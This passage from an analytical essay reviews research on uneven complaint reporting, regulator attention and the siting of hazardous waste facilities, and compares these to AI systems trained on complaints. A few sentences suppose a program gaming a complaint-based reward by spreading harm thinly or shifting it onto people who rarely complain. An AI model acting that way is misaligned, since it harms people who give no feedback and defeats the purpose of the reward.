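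The parks department, where Bhandaram worked, used the estimates to locate delays. For incidents in the highest risk class, the median time from occurrence to repair was about 2 days in Manhattan and 14 in Queens. Manhattan's incidents were typically repaired before anyone in another borough had reported theirs. In the Bronx, residents reported quickly but the department was slow to respond. Equal delays everywhere would have made repairs about two and a half times as fast in Queens and half as fast in Manhattan.

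Liu and colleagues say the estimates inform the department's decisions. The department was considering ranking incidents by when they probably occurred instead of when someone reported them, putting more resources into neighborhoods with long reporting delays, and sending inspectors to places where people report little. Faster repairs alone could bring the other boroughs level with Brooklyn, but matching Manhattan would also require earlier reports or inspections that don't wait for a report.

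The method needs independent witnesses, so it suits trees and potholes better than bedbugs in an apartment. It also needs a first report, so the estimated rates describe only incidents that somebody reported.

### Heat complaints in similar buildings

When an apartment has no heat, usually only the tenants know. Kontokosta, Hong and Korsberg (2017), in *Equity in 311 Reporting*, compared complaints about heat and hot water in New York buildings of similar condition. Using data from 2013 to 2016 on 139,993 multiple dwellings whose owners lived elsewhere, they trained a model to predict official heating violations from features such as property value, age, ownership and boiler type. They then compared the model's predictions for the winter of 2016–2017 with that winter's complaints.

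| | No complaint | At least one complaint |
|---|---|---|
| No violation predicted | 98,526 buildings | 7,498 buildings |
| Violation predicted | 19,317 buildings | 14,652 buildings |

The researchers classed a building as under-reporting if it had a predicted violation but no complaint, and as over-reporting if it had a complaint but no predicted violation. They found 19,317 under-reporting buildings, 13.8% of the sample, and 7,498 over-reporting ones. Compared with the over-reporting buildings, the under-reporting ones were in neighborhoods with lower rents and incomes, higher unemployment, more minority residents and more people with limited English. The neighborhoods of over-reporting buildings had more elderly, female and college-educated residents.

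The 13.8% figure is probably too high. The model predicted violations in 24% of the buildings, but only about 5% had received one in the earlier period, so many of the buildings with no complaints may have been warm. The model was 75% accurate and had no information on how well landlords maintained their buildings or responded to tenants. Some tenants may have had no reason to call the city because the landlord fixed the boiler. However, the model probably also underestimates problems in buildings whose tenants never call. Heating inspections in New York usually follow a tenant's complaint, so these buildings would have few violations in the records used to train the model. The comparisons also took one trait at a time and described neighborhoods, not the people who did or did not call.

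The city inspections that Balachandar and colleagues used avoid much of this problem. In their data, among neighborhoods in equal condition, those with richer, whiter, older or more educated residents reported more, as did denser ones. The heating study and the tree data from the same city show the same pattern for income, race and education. The age result conflicts with the tree data, in which neighborhoods with older residents reported problems more slowly.

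Balachandar and colleagues also found that a model that is better at predicting complaints can be worse at finding problems. Their model trained only on reports predicted future reports better than the combined model did, with a correlation of 0.54 against 0.24, but the combined model was far better at predicting the inspectors' ratings. A city that chose between the two by how well they forecast complaints would choose the model that was worse at predicting the condition of its streets.

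The same error can enter a reward meant to prevent unequal treatment. In *Scaling the Queue*, Aldridge, Donat and colleagues (2026) trained systems to sort complaints to New York's buildings department by urgency, with a reward for treating neighborhoods equally. That reward divides the number of escalated cases by the number of complaints. In the example of the two districts, escalating the same share of complaints from each would look fair even though the west had twice as many problems. Aldridge and colleagues recognize this weakness and recommend first correcting the complaint counts for reporting rates.

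### Regulators and active voters

A gap in complaints matters more if officials act on pressure. Gray, Shadbegian and Wolverton (2010), in *Environmental Justice*, a working paper on the website of the US Environmental Protection Agency, examined whether regulators pay more attention to polluting plants in politically active places. They start from a regulator who counts the benefit of cleaning up plant $i$ as

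$$MB_i = \iint \alpha_{xy}\, S_{xy}\, E_{xy}\, \rho_{xy}\; dx\, dy.$$

At each point $(x, y)$ near the plant, $\rho$ is the population density, $E$ is the exposure to pollution, $S$ is people's sensitivity to it, and $\alpha$ is the weight the regulator gives the people there. If $\alpha$ reflects how much trouble people can make for the regulator, it has the same effect as the reporting rates in the depot example.

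Gray and colleagues collected data on 1,616 manufacturing plants near Los Angeles, Boston, Columbus and Houston. On average, state and federal regulators carried out 0.5 air pollution inspections and 0.27 enforcement actions per plant between 2000 and 2002. The researchers used county turnout in the 2000 presidential election as a proxy for political activity, much as James Hamilton had in a 1995 study of waste facilities. After controlling for plant size, fuel use, industry and other characteristics, they found that plants in counties with turnout about 8 percentage points higher had roughly 0.3 more inspections. Enforcement actions also increased with turnout.

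The results for disadvantaged groups were much weaker. Plants in areas with more minority residents received somewhat fewer inspections and enforcement actions, but the differences were small and nearly always statistically insignificant. Plants in poorer areas received somewhat more attention, which Gray and colleagues had not expected. In one model, a poverty rate about 10 percentage points higher within a mile of the plant was associated with 0.15 more inspections, but the estimate was not significant in a model better suited to count data.

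This is evidence that regulators attend more to politically active counties, but it does not show that complaints are the reason. Turnout is a county average, and counties differ in many other ways. More inspections did not clearly lead to cleaner air either, since turnout had no significant association with any of the pollutants. The findings are also a reason not to assume that poor neighborhoods complain less. Liu and colleagues offer some support for using turnout to measure readiness to complain. In New York, the reporting rates they predicted from a tract's social makeup correlated at 0.33 with its residents' voting record.

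### Why large groups may not object

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic explanation of why a widespread harm can meet little resistance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a group's effort succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who did nothing. Let $V$ be the total gain to the group, $F_i$ the share that goes to person $i$, and $C$ the cost of securing it. A self-interested person will pay for the effort alone only if

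$$F_i V > C.$$

Suppose a new flight path costs 10,000 households $30 a year each, and a $20,000 legal challenge would certainly stop it for a year. The households would save $300,000 in total, and splitting the legal bill equally would cost each of them only $2. But no household would gain by spending $20,000 to save $30, and each would enjoy the quiet even if others paid. If the flight path instead cost two hotels $150,000 a year each, either hotel would gain by suing alone. The total harm is the same in both cases, but only the hotels are likely to sue.

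Olson argued that large groups can organize if members receive something that others don't, such as cheap insurance, or if those who stay out face a penalty. Labor unions, for example, have relied on rules that make membership a condition of employment. Many groups without such incentives have no lobby, and Olson's examples included migrant farm workers, taxpayers and consumers.

The reporting rate depends on who bears a harm and also on how much each person loses, which the studies of neighborhoods leave out. A person who complains readily about a large loss may ignore a small one. A system trained to reduce complaints could therefore earn a higher reward by dividing one large loss among thousands of people, even if the total loss grew.

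Olson's argument is strongest where objecting is hard. A call to 311 takes a few minutes, and some people make it out of habit or duty. The argument also fits voting poorly, since people vote even though a single vote almost never decides an election. In both New York and Chicago, denser neighborhoods reported problems faster. The extra witnesses would not have sped up reporting if everyone had left the call to someone else. Having more people around therefore seems to help get visible problems reported when complaining is easy.

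### The case for relying on complaints

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz defended complaints as a way of supervising government. They argued that the US Congress preferred "fire-alarm" oversight of federal agencies to "police-patrol" oversight, and that critics who accused it of neglecting its duty had overlooked this. In fire-alarm oversight, legislators set up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, object to them and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress itself. In police-patrol oversight, legislators check a sample of an agency's actions for violations.

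Overseers who patrol, by checking a sample of decisions, spend much of their time on decisions that harm nobody and still miss violations outside the sample. Overseers who respond to alarms, or complaints, look at decisions that somebody minds, and the people who complain do part of the work of finding the problem. McCubbins and Schwartz accepted that relying on complaints favors individuals and organized interests over the public at large, but thought that whether this was a fault depended on one's political views.

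Their argument depends on complaints becoming more likely as problems get worse, and in the city data they do. Liu and colleagues found that New Yorkers reported hazardous trees at about 3.3 times the rate of illegal tree damage. That comparison relies on the first caller's description, but the reporting rate was also 27% higher for each standard deviation of inspector-assessed risk. In Chicago, open fire hydrants had the highest reporting rate of any category. Balachandar and colleagues likewise found more reports where inspectors had found worse conditions. Liu and colleagues also cite a study of Kansas City, Missouri, in which low-income and minority neighborhoods reported street defects and nuisances less often but gave priority to more serious problems.

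For street trees, the type of problem affects how quickly residents report it more than the borough does. Residents take an estimated 4.3 days to report a severe hazard in Queens and 15.9 days to report illegal tree damage in Manhattan. A department that sent its crews to hazards first would get most of the urgent cases right in both boroughs. But residents took months to report problems with roots and sewers, partly because these are often hidden underground, where a slow leak can do serious damage.

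Complaints are therefore useful for ranking visible problems within one neighborhood. They are less reliable for comparing neighborhoods and, by Olson's argument, probably of little use when many people each lose a little and objecting is burdensome. McCubbins and Schwartz also assumed that an alarm would lead someone to investigate and remedy the grievance. Unlike a parks department that sends an inspector after each call, a routing program rewarded whenever complaints fall does not use complaints in this way.

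## Whether hazardous facilities go where little opposition is expected

A company that wants to build a hazardous waste plant has an incentive much like the routing program's. Neighbors who object can demand compensation, sue, or persuade officials to refuse a permit, which delays the company and costs it money. The company can reduce the delays and costs by making the plant safer or by building near people who will oppose it less. The "path of least resistance" hypothesis is that unwanted facilities go where companies and officials expect the least effective opposition. Researchers can test it because a plant has a known address and opening date, and the census records who lived nearby at the time.

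A neighborhood with little power to object often has other features that attract waste companies, such as cheap land, so a cluster of plants there could have several explanations.

### Prejudice, compensation and collective action

*Testing for environmental racism* (Hamilton, 1995) compared three explanations of why exposure to environmental risks differs by race. One is pure discrimination, in which polluters or the politicians who approve sites care about the neighbors' race itself, and would accept more expensive land or longer truck trips to keep a plant away from white residents. If this is right, race should predict where plants are located even among neighborhoods with the same incomes, land prices and political activity.

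The compensation explanation draws on a 1960 argument by the economist Ronald Coase. As Resources' *Protest Property Rights and Hazardous Waste* summarizes it, if bargaining is free, resources go to their most efficient use whoever has the legal rights, although the rights do affect who ends up richer. If residents can refuse a plant unless the company pays them enough to accept it, the company will look for the place where it would pay the least in total, which will tend to have few people, cheap houses and residents who would settle for less. If the company has the right to build, residents must pay it to stay away, and poor residents can offer less. The plant may end up near poor people under either rule, but they receive money only if they have the right to refuse. On this account, income, education and house prices should predict where plants go, and residents' readiness to organize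 should make no difference.

In practice bargaining is costly, and according to Resources, neither the firm, the community nor its residents have a clear right to decide where a hazardous waste facility goes. Residents can then get compensation or block the facility only if they organize, which is hard for the reasons Olson gave. This collective action explanation predicts that plants will go to politically inactive places even when more active ones have the same incomes and house prices.

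A simple formula helps to compare the explanations. For each possible site $i$, let $D_i$ be the payment that would fully compensate the neighbors, $p_i$ the chance that they organize well enough to get it, and $L_i$ the company's other costs, such as land and transport. A company that ignores race will choose the site with the lowest value of

$$L_i + p_i D_i.$$

If $p_i$ is 1 everywhere, the company pays for all the damage it does. If $p_i$ varies, it has the same effect as the reporting rates in the depot example. Suppose a plant would do $10 million of damage at site A, where residents have an 80% chance of making the company pay, and $15 million at site B, where they have a 20% chance. The company expects to pay $8 million at A and $3 million at B. It will build at B unless its other costs are more than $5 million lower at A. Hamilton (1993) argues more generally in *Politics and Social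 Costs* that because communities differ in their ability to organize, the site with the least political opposition may not be the one where a plant does the least harm.

Full compensation would not entirely solve this. A family short of cash might accept $1,000 for a smell that a rich family would not tolerate for $10,000, even if both found it equally unpleasant. A company that paid all the residents what they would accept could still build where people would suffer more.

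### Where waste companies planned to expand

Hamilton tested these explanations using the plans of commercial hazardous waste facilities for 1987 to 1992. In the 1995 study, the average nonwhite share of the population was 25% in zip codes where companies planned a net expansion of capacity and 18% in the others.

These averages alone cannot separate the explanations, since race, income and voter turnout are related. Hamilton therefore used regressions to estimate how each was associated with expansion, holding the others constant. According to *Layers of injustice* (Brodin and Guignet, 2024), the 1993 results showed that companies were less likely to choose communities with higher turnout. *Historical Context and Hazardous Waste Facility Siting* (Saha and Mohai, 2005) reports that the measures of public opposition had an independent and significant effect in both of Hamilton's studies. Hamilton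 concluded that differences in the likelihood of collective action best explained the companies' choices. The expanding facilities also tended to be in zip codes with lower house values and, to a lesser extent, lower incomes, so compensation costs may have mattered too.

Companies' expansion plans are unusually good evidence on this question. Poor people living around an old plant may have been there first or moved in later because the housing was cheap, but nobody could have moved in because of an expansion that had not happened yet. Plans also come before most of the opposition. A map of completed expansions would leave out projects that residents had defeated, so it would show expansion in places with little opposition even if companies had ignored opposition when choosing where to expand. Since the plans already show this pattern, the companies probably anticipated resistance. However,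 residents' earlier moves may still have shaped neighborhoods that already had a plant, and a company deciding where to expand has fewer options than one looking for a new site.

Turnout is a crude measure of this resistance, since people can vote regularly without ever fighting a permit. Hamilton also had it only by county, so two zip codes in the same county got the same figure even if one had a strong residents' association and the other had none. Errors of this kind usually make a real relationship look weaker than it is. But, as in the study by Gray and colleagues, county turnout may also reflect other differences between counties, such as the local demand for waste disposal. The measure gets some support from two studies cited by Brodin and Guignet of Superfund, the federal program for the worst contaminated sites. In both, cleanup went faster where turnout or political involvement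 was higher.

Racism may still be relevant to this result. Hamilton observed that people's readiness to organize may depend on their resources and on whether they think it would achieve anything. Residents whom officials have ignored for decades have less reason to attend another hearing. A company that chose sites only by expected opposition would then reproduce the effects of earlier discrimination, whatever its managers thought about race.

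### Advice on finding a site with little opposition

Statistics on expansion show what companies chose but not why. A 1984 report gives some idea of the reasoning. In it, Cerrell Associates, a Los Angeles consulting firm, advised California's Waste Management Board on the politics of siting waste-to-energy plants, which burn garbage to produce power. Unlike the facilities Hamilton studied, these plants mostly take ordinary municipal waste. Energy Justice Network's *Cerrell Associates’ Environmental Discrimination* reproduces the report after an opening page by campaigners.

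The consultants sent a questionnaire to the backers of 48 projects, and 54% replied. Of these projects, 33 were large and the rest were small plants at private institutions and schools. The consultants also interviewed people in the industry and reviewed earlier research on public opinion. From this they derived seven political criteria for choosing a site: the type of facility, its size, its economic benefits, the community's history, the market the facility would serve, its location and a "personality profile" of the people nearby.

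According to the profile, older people, conservatives and people without a college education were the least likely to oppose a plant. The consultants advised against having middle-class or richer neighborhoods within at least the one-mile and five-mile radii of a site. They wrote that all social groups tend to resent a nearby plant, but the better-off "possess better resources to effectuate their opposition." This reason closely matches the second premise of the argument about complaints.

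The report's claims are more tentative than its reputation among campaigners suggests. The consultants drew most of their profile from earlier surveys of attitudes to nuclear power, pollution and similar subjects, and they called low income an unreliable sign of acceptance. They told developers to expect opposition in poor neighborhoods as well, and found no evidence that rural communities in California were more willing to accept a plant. Their indicators did not include race.

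In California, the location of a plant's customers seemed to matter more than its neighbors' personalities. All six projects that the report lists as apparently successful would mainly serve local customers. Of the six that opponents had delayed or defeated, four would mainly serve customers elsewhere, one would serve local customers, and the market of the other was unknown. The town of Brisbane voted 907 to 337 against a plant for San Francisco's garbage. Senior citizens helped lead the opposition, although the profile counted older people as unlikely opponents.

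Some of the advice would also have reduced harm. The consultants preferred heavy industrial areas with few homes or shops nearby, where a plant would annoy fewer people. They also recommended giving likely opponents a real say before choosing a site, as Long Beach had done. Environmental groups there had defeated an oil pipeline a few years earlier, so the developers of a waste-to-energy plant expected opposition and bargained with the people who could organize it. They gave a citizens' committee several possible sites and let it reject any of them or the whole project. The groups supported the plant after changes to its design. However, people without an organization had less chance of a seat on the committee.

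It is unclear whether the report influenced later decisions. On their page, the campaigners call it the "Master Plan" for siting and note that, of 43 incinerators planned for California, the three that companies or cities built were in communities of color. But the report already lists the Long Beach site as accepted and one in the city of Commerce as well advanced, so its advice cannot explain the choice of those two sites. The campaigners also argue that almost every new group helped since 1984 by the Center for Health, Environment and Justice, a campaigning organization, fits the profile. Groups that seek such help are usually resisting something, so this is also evidence that people who fit the profile do resist. The report does show that a state agency commissioned a forecast of who would object and was advised to use it in choosing sites.

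There is better evidence from Japan that planners act on forecasts of opposition. The political scientist Daniel Aldrich argues in *Site Fights* that state agencies choosing sites for nuclear plants, dams and airports first try to avoid conflict, despite what they say in public. Using data on about 500 Japanese villages and towns, Aldrich (2005) found that authorities put these facilities where fewer pressure groups opposed them and more supported them. Once a town had accepted one facility, adding others was much easier than starting somewhere new.

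Japan also shows that low opposition is not always a sign of powerlessness. Aldrich (2008) notes in *Location, location, location* that powerful politicians sometimes seek such facilities for their own constituencies. A town may accept a dam quietly because it wants the jobs. The same study found that the authorities were less likely to complete a project where civil society was stronger, so opposition can affect where facilities end up both when planners choose sites and when residents fight the projects.

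### Michigan before and after the rise of opposition

If hazardous waste facilities go where little opposition is expected, disparities in siting should be small while hardly anyone objects to the facilities and should grow once some neighborhoods begin to fight them. Saha and Mohai tested this prediction on commercial hazardous waste facilities that opened in Michigan between about 1950 and 1990.

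They divided these decades into three periods. Before 1970, opposition was rare and local officials approved waste plants much as they approved other industry. Opposition grew during the 1970s and became widespread after news coverage of Love Canal, a neighborhood near Niagara Falls that stood on buried chemical waste. A Michigan act of 1979 moved the main decision from local governments to a state agency, which had to approve any proposal that met the legal and technical requirements. Formal public comment began only after the agency had issued a draft permit. Residents could still delay a project with appeals and lawsuits, but that took lawyers, experts and money.

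Saha and Mohai drew a circle with a one-mile radius around each of 23 facilities and estimated the population inside it from census data. They compared these residents with people elsewhere in the same metropolitan areas or, outside those areas, the same counties. The table uses the census at the start of each decade. (One of the two facilities under the 1950s had in fact opened in 1948.)

| Decade of opening | Facilities | Nonwhite share within a mile | Nonwhite share elsewhere | Family income, relative to elsewhere | House value, relative to elsewhere |
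|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 2 | under 1% | 12% | +11% | −5% |
| 1960s | 5 | about 1% | 14% | −4% | −10% |
| 1970s | 8 | 46% | 16% | −23% | −37% |
| 1980s | 8 | 53% | 22% | −38% | −52% |

The timing counts against any explanation that relies on a constant cause. Companies already wanted cheap land in 1955, and racial prejudice existed long before 1970. Neither fact alone explains why the earlier plants opened in white neighborhoods with ordinary incomes and the later ones in poorer neighborhoods with many Black residents. Growing opposition could explain it, because companies had little reason to avoid organized neighborhoods until those neighborhoods began to oppose plants. A study of St. Louis that Saha and Mohai cite found a similar change. Until 1975, Black residents were not overrepresented near hazardous waste sites there, but later sites were in mainly Black neighborhoods.

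However, the timing does not clearly show whether collective action or compensation caused the shift. People who learn that a waste plant is dangerous become more willing to fight it and also want more money to live beside it. If the amount richer people wanted rose by more, a company that compensated everyone in full would also have turned toward poor neighborhoods at about the same time. In the formula, Love Canal probably raised both $p_i$ and $D_i$, and the Michigan study measured neither for individual neighborhoods.

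Detroit was also losing industry and white residents during these decades, and five of the eight facilities from the 1980s opened inside the city. Neighborhoods around the 1970s facilities lost 9% of their housing units in that decade, and those around the 1980s facilities lost 24% in the 1980s. Cheap sites and weak opposition therefore increasingly occurred in the same places. Saha and Mohai also discuss a "path of most assistance," in which officials attract polluting industry to poor areas through zoning and redevelopment. A company may then choose a site because of this help, without worrying much about protest.

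Saha and Mohai expected the disparities to keep growing in the 1980s. Those in income and house values did, but the racial gap narrowed slightly, with the nonwhite share near new facilities falling from 2.9 to 2.4 times the share elsewhere. They suggest that minority communities may have been getting better at organizing, which would fit the hypothesis, but they proposed this after seeing the result and had no data from the 1990s to test it.

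The sample is small, with only seven facilities from before 1970, all but one of them in the Detroit area. It includes only facilities still operating in 1989, so it has no data on who lived near early plants that had closed by then. Saha and Mohai also combined the residents of all the circles from each decade, which gives crowded parts of Detroit far more influence on the averages than Alpena, in northern Michigan, where two of the 1980s plants opened. The change around 1970 is too large to dismiss, but a few urban sites could account for much of it.

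No new commercial facility opened in Michigan between 1989 and the time of the study, though existing ones could still grow. In January 2020 the state allowed U.S. Ecology North to increase its storage capacity nine-fold. The Great Lakes Environmental Law Center (2022), in a complaint on behalf of residents of Detroit and nearby Hamtramck, accused the state agency of a pattern of neglect toward communities of color in licensing such facilities. The complaint gives one side's account, but people near hazardous facilities often do object, and their problem may be a lack of influence.

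### How far siting resembles training

Given the expansion plans and the Japanese data, expected opposition probably affects where hazardous facilities go. These studies don't show how much extra harm this causes, because none measured the harm the same plant would have done to people at the sites planners avoided. A company can reduce objections by changing who bears the harm, as can an AI system trained on complaints.

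Planners also sometimes learn from complaints as a training process would, without needing to forecast opposition. The Cerrell report describes city governments that proposed a landfill, met opposition and moved the site to a less troublesome part of the same community.

But a developer cannot do this often, because every failed proposal may waste years of work. Companies and agencies therefore try to forecast opposition before they announce a site, using facts they can look up, such as voter turnout, education and past protests. A routing program in training gets feedback after every trip and can try thousands of routes, so it doesn't need to predict who will complain. It may identify groups that rarely complain and that no consultant would have listed, such as people whose phones cannot load the complaint form. However, a program that learns only from its own results has to expose people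 to harm before it can learn whether they complain, whereas a developer can avoid a well-organized neighborhood without proposing a plant there.

Using a reward model makes AI training more like facility siting, because both then involve predicting people's reactions. The reward model predicts how people would rate outputs that nobody has rated, but it learns from past ratings and has no direct information about people who gave none. A waste plant developer, by contrast, can study a neighborhood that has never faced such a plant and make a deliberate guess about how its residents would react.

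A company that picks a town because it expects little opposition may leave evidence of that reason in a consultant's report or an email. A program trained on complaints may leave no such record, so an investigator has to run experiments on it, such as retraining it with different reporting rates. A program's mistakes are also easier to reverse. An incinerator stays where it is for decades even if its neighbors later organize, while a truck-routing program that is still in training can return trucks to their earlier routes if residents start to complain.

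In a siting dispute, money and connections help determine who can stop a plant, and one lawsuit by a rich homeowners' association may matter more than a thousand letters. In a simple system of thumbs-down ratings, however, a poor user's click lowers the reward as much as a rich user's. A system trained on complaints would therefore not necessarily harm the same groups that lose siting disputes. For such a system, whether people give feedback at all may matter more than how much power they have. A family near a planned incinerator may at least hear about it in time to attend a hearing, but people get no such notice when a chatbot gives a user bad advice about them.

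## Whether disparities near facilities come from siting or from later moves

A map of hazardous facilities and the people who live near them today does not show who lived there when the companies chose the sites. Suppose the depot's trucks had run through district B for 20 years. Residents who could afford to leave might have left, lowering rents and drawing in poorer families. The district would now be poor even if its residents had been rich and vocal when the trucks first came.

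Mohai and Saha (2015), in *Which came first, people or pollution?*, distinguish two processes that could each leave poor or minority people concentrated near hazards. In disparate siting, companies put hazards where these groups already live. In post-siting demographic change, the hazard comes first, and then poor or minority people move in or other residents move out. Only disparate siting directly supports the displacement argument, which requires that people unlikely to object were already there. Someone who rents a cheap apartment beside an old incinerator suffers from the smoke, but that tenant's silence was not why the builders chose the site. Disparate siting alone does not prove displacement either, since the company may have wanted cheap land.

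Later moves can still affect a company's next decision. If people who complain less replace the residents who used to object, the company will find it easier to expand, and Hamilton's study suggests that companies take this into account.

### Landfills in the Southeast and in Houston

Been's *Locally Undesirable Land Uses in Minority Neighborhoods* reexamined two groups of sites that campaigners had often cited as evidence of racist siting. One group consisted of four hazardous waste landfills in the southeastern United States that opened in the 1970s. Around the time the sites were chosen, the Black share of the population near each landfill was 1.6 to 3.3 times the share in its state. The Black share then fell near all four landfills, and by about a third near the two in South Carolina. The disparity therefore existed from the start, and later moves reduced it. Been suggests that white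 workers may have come for jobs at the landfills.

In Houston, three of seven landfills opened in census tracts where the Black share of the population was higher than in the city as a whole. By 1990 all seven tracts had a higher share than the city, and most had become poorer relative to the surrounding county. Vicki Been concluded that siting and later moves had probably both contributed to the disparity. But her study compared these tracts with Houston as a whole, not with similar tracts that had no landfill, so the populations of the landfill tracts might have changed in the same way without the landfills.

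Where a neighborhood's boundaries are drawn can also change the result. The sociologist Robert Bullard, whose Houston study Been was extending, had counted two landfill sites as in a Black neighborhood, although their census tract was mostly white. He had visited the area and seen a cluster of Black residents close to the sites.

### Census tracts and circles

Many early studies compared the tracts that contain a facility with all other tracts. This method works poorly if the facility is near the edge of its tract, because it counts people across the road as living elsewhere. Distance-based methods compare people within a circle around the facility with those outside it.

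Suppose a plant stands near the edge of its tract in a city with these residents:

| Area | Residents | Black residents | Black share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant's own tract | 4,000 | 600 | 15% |
| The tract across the road | 4,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| The rest of the city | 40,000 | 5,200 | 13% |

The tract-based method compares a Black population share of 15% in the plant's tract with 16% everywhere else, so Black residents appear slightly underrepresented near the plant. Distance-based methods instead count people within a circle around the plant. If the circle covers a quarter of the plant's tract and three quarters of the tract across the road, one such method, areal apportionment, counts the same fractions of each tract's population. That gives 4,000 people, 1,650 of them Black, or 41% inside the circle compared with 14% outside. Another distance-based method, 50% areal containment,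 counts a whole tract as nearby if at least half its area lies in the circle. It would include everyone in the tract across the road and nobody from the plant's own tract, for a comparison of 50% with 13%.

Areal apportionment assumes people are spread evenly across each tract, which can be badly wrong in a large one. But tract borders matter, since 71% of US commercial hazardous waste facilities are within half a mile of the edge of their tract, according to Mohai and Saha. They report that these tracts range from 0.07 to 7,521 square miles.

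Anderton and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts used both kinds of comparison in a 1994 study of 454 such facilities. The company Waste Management and the Institute for Chemical Waste Management sponsored the study. GAO's *Hazardous and Nonhazardous Waste* (1995), a review by the US Congress's audit office, gives the results for metropolitan areas.

| | Tracts with a facility | All other tracts | Tracts within 2.5 miles | Tracts farther away |
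|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 14.5% | 15.2% | 24.7% | 13.6% |
| Hispanic residents | 9.4% | 7.7% | 10.7% | 7.3% |
| Families in poverty | 14.5% | 13.9% | 19% | 13.1% |

Anderton and colleagues concluded that there was no consistent national association between the facilities and race or poverty, because the result depended on the area they chose. The only strong and consistent predictor they found was the share of residents who worked in manufacturing.

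A circle with a radius of 2.5 miles is better than a single census tract for measuring who bears the harm, because smells and truck traffic cross tract borders. Been cites research that found lower house prices as far as six miles from toxic sites. The circle is less helpful for explaining why a company chose a site. It covers nearly 20 square miles, and in a big city it may include many neighborhoods that had no influence on the choice. The gap between the circle and the suburbs would be much the same if the company simply wanted industrial land near the center.

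Percentages can also mislead about how many people a siting decision harms. In one of Been's examples, a company chooses between a community of 5,000 people, 12% of them minorities, and one of 1,000 people, 20% of them minorities. Choosing the second looks more unfair by the usual percentage measure, but it exposes 200 minority residents instead of 600.

### Who lived there when the facilities opened

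According to a companion review by Mohai and Saha, only two national studies before 2015 had tested both siting and later moves. Both used the tract-based method, and neither found convincing evidence for either process. For their own study, Mohai and Saha started with 413 commercial hazardous waste facilities operating in 1999 and selected the 319 that had opened between 1966 and 1995. They drew a circle of 3 km radius around each one and took the residents' characteristics from the census closest to its opening.

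The study grouped the facilities into six five-year periods. In every period, the areas inside the circles had a lower share of white residents and higher shares of Black and Hispanic residents than the areas outside. When the study repeated the comparison using only the tracts that contained the facilities, most of these differences shrank or disappeared, and some reversed.

Near facilities that opened from 1976 onward, white residents had begun leaving, and the Hispanic and Asian populations had begun growing, a decade or two before the facilities opened. The number of Black residents changed little near most groups of facilities. The gaps for white and Hispanic residents generally widened after the facilities opened, but because the change began earlier, this doesn't by itself show that the facilities drove white residents away. Mohai and Saha concluded that neighborhoods already in transition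 attract hazardous facilities.

That conclusion relies on the assumption that pollution began with the new facility. Waste companies often build near older industry, so white residents who left in the 1960s, before the waste facility was built, may have been escaping pollution from a refinery or foundry that was already there.

The study also has no data on facilities that had closed by 1999. For three of the six periods, the closest census came up to four years after a facility opened, so the figures for the time of siting may reflect some early moves. But a few years of moving could hardly produce a large gap, and companies usually choose a site well before they open a facility there.

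### Race after accounting for property values and jobs

A gap in racial shares could arise because companies seek cheap land or industrial workers. Mohai and Saha tested this with regressions that predicted which tracts would be near a new facility. They first used only each tract's racial and ethnic makeup, then added its average property value and its shares of college graduates, professional workers and manual workers. In the table, a positive number means that tracts with a higher share of the group were more likely to be near a new facility. Parentheses mark results that were not statistically significant.

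| Years of opening | Facilities | Black share, race and ethnicity only | Black share, with controls | Hispanic share, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–1970 | 26 | 0.78 | −1.38 | 1.10 |
| 1971–1975 | 55 | 1.12 | −0.53 | (0.26) |
| 1976–1980 | 88 | 1.03 | 0.79 | 1.85 |
| 1981–1985 | 68 | 2.24 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| 1986–1990 | 58 | 0.64 | (0.29) | 1.67 |
| 1991–1995 | 24 | (0.29) | (−0.26) | (−3.30) |

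The numbers are changes in log odds. With the controls included, a tract whose Black share was 50 percentage points higher had about 2.6 times the odds of being near a facility that opened in 1981–1985, but half the odds of being near one that opened in 1966–1970. The negative numbers mean that among tracts with similar property values, education and jobs, those with more Black residents were less likely to be near an early facility. They don't show that Black residents lived farther from these facilities overall, because the estimates without controls are positive.

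Mohai and Saha conclude that race remained a significant predictor in the expected direction in nearly all periods, but their results for individual groups are weaker. With controls, the Black share had a clear positive association only for 1976–1985, although nearly half the facilities opened in those years. The Hispanic share had a clear positive association in four periods. For 1991–1995, only the Asian and Pacific Islander share did. With just 24 facilities in that period, the other estimates are too imprecise to show that the disparities had ended.

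Property values had no clear association with siting before 1981, but from then on facilities tended to go to tracts with lower values. Cheap land therefore does not explain the earlier pattern well, though home values may be a poor guide to the price of industrial lots. In four of the six periods, tracts with more professionals and managers were less likely to be near a new facility. Mohai and Saha take this as support for the path of least resistance explanation, since such residents have more political influence. But professionals may also live farther from industrial districts for reasons unrelated to waste companies.

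### Fossil-fuel power plants since 1900

By contrast, *The Social Lifecycle Impacts of Power Plant Siting* (Clay, Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues, 2025) found little sign that power companies favored counties with higher Black population shares. The study estimated what predicted a US county's first fossil-fuel plant in each decade from 1900 to 2020. Population, manufacturing jobs and access to railroads were better predictors in most decades. The exceptions were the 1980s and 1990s, when a one-standard-deviation increase in a county's Black share raised the chance of a first plant by about 2 percentage points.

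Clay and colleagues then compared how the Black share changed in counties that got a plant and in counties that never did. If it rose from 10% to 18% in counties with a plant and from 10% to 13% in the others, for example, they would attribute 5 points of the increase to the plant. They estimated the actual increase at up to 5 points on average, 50 to 70 years after a county's first plant, though elsewhere in the paper they report about 10 points by the seventh decade. The increase came entirely from counties that got their first plant before 1950.

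This estimate is correct only if the Black share would have changed equally in both groups of counties without the plants. That is doubtful, because between 1910 and 1970 millions of Black Americans moved from the South to northern cities, many of which already had power plants and factories. Clay and colleagues discuss this migration as a likely part of the explanation. Some of the increase near early plants may therefore have happened even without them, because people were moving to industrial cities for jobs.

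The early decades are also a weak test of whether companies avoid opposition. Clay and colleagues cite evidence that new coal plants raised local house prices in the early 20th century, because people valued the electricity more than they minded the smoke. White communities may have lobbied for plants. By the middle of the century plants were lowering prices, and public concern about air pollution grew in the decades that followed. The small disparities of the 1980s and 1990s and the Michigan results both fit the idea that siting became more unequal once people objected, but Clay and colleagues offer this only as speculation.

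County data also don't show where in a county a company built its plant. A company could choose a county with few Black residents and still build beside the county's only Black neighborhood. The siting analysis covers only each county's first plant, so it would omit a second plant opened in 1965, even if many Black residents had arrived by then. Counties that got plants early kept adding capacity, partly by building new plants, so these omissions could matter. The finding that companies did not favor counties with more Black residents is good evidence about regional choices, but it cannot rule out disparate siting within a county.

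### Who moves away from pollution

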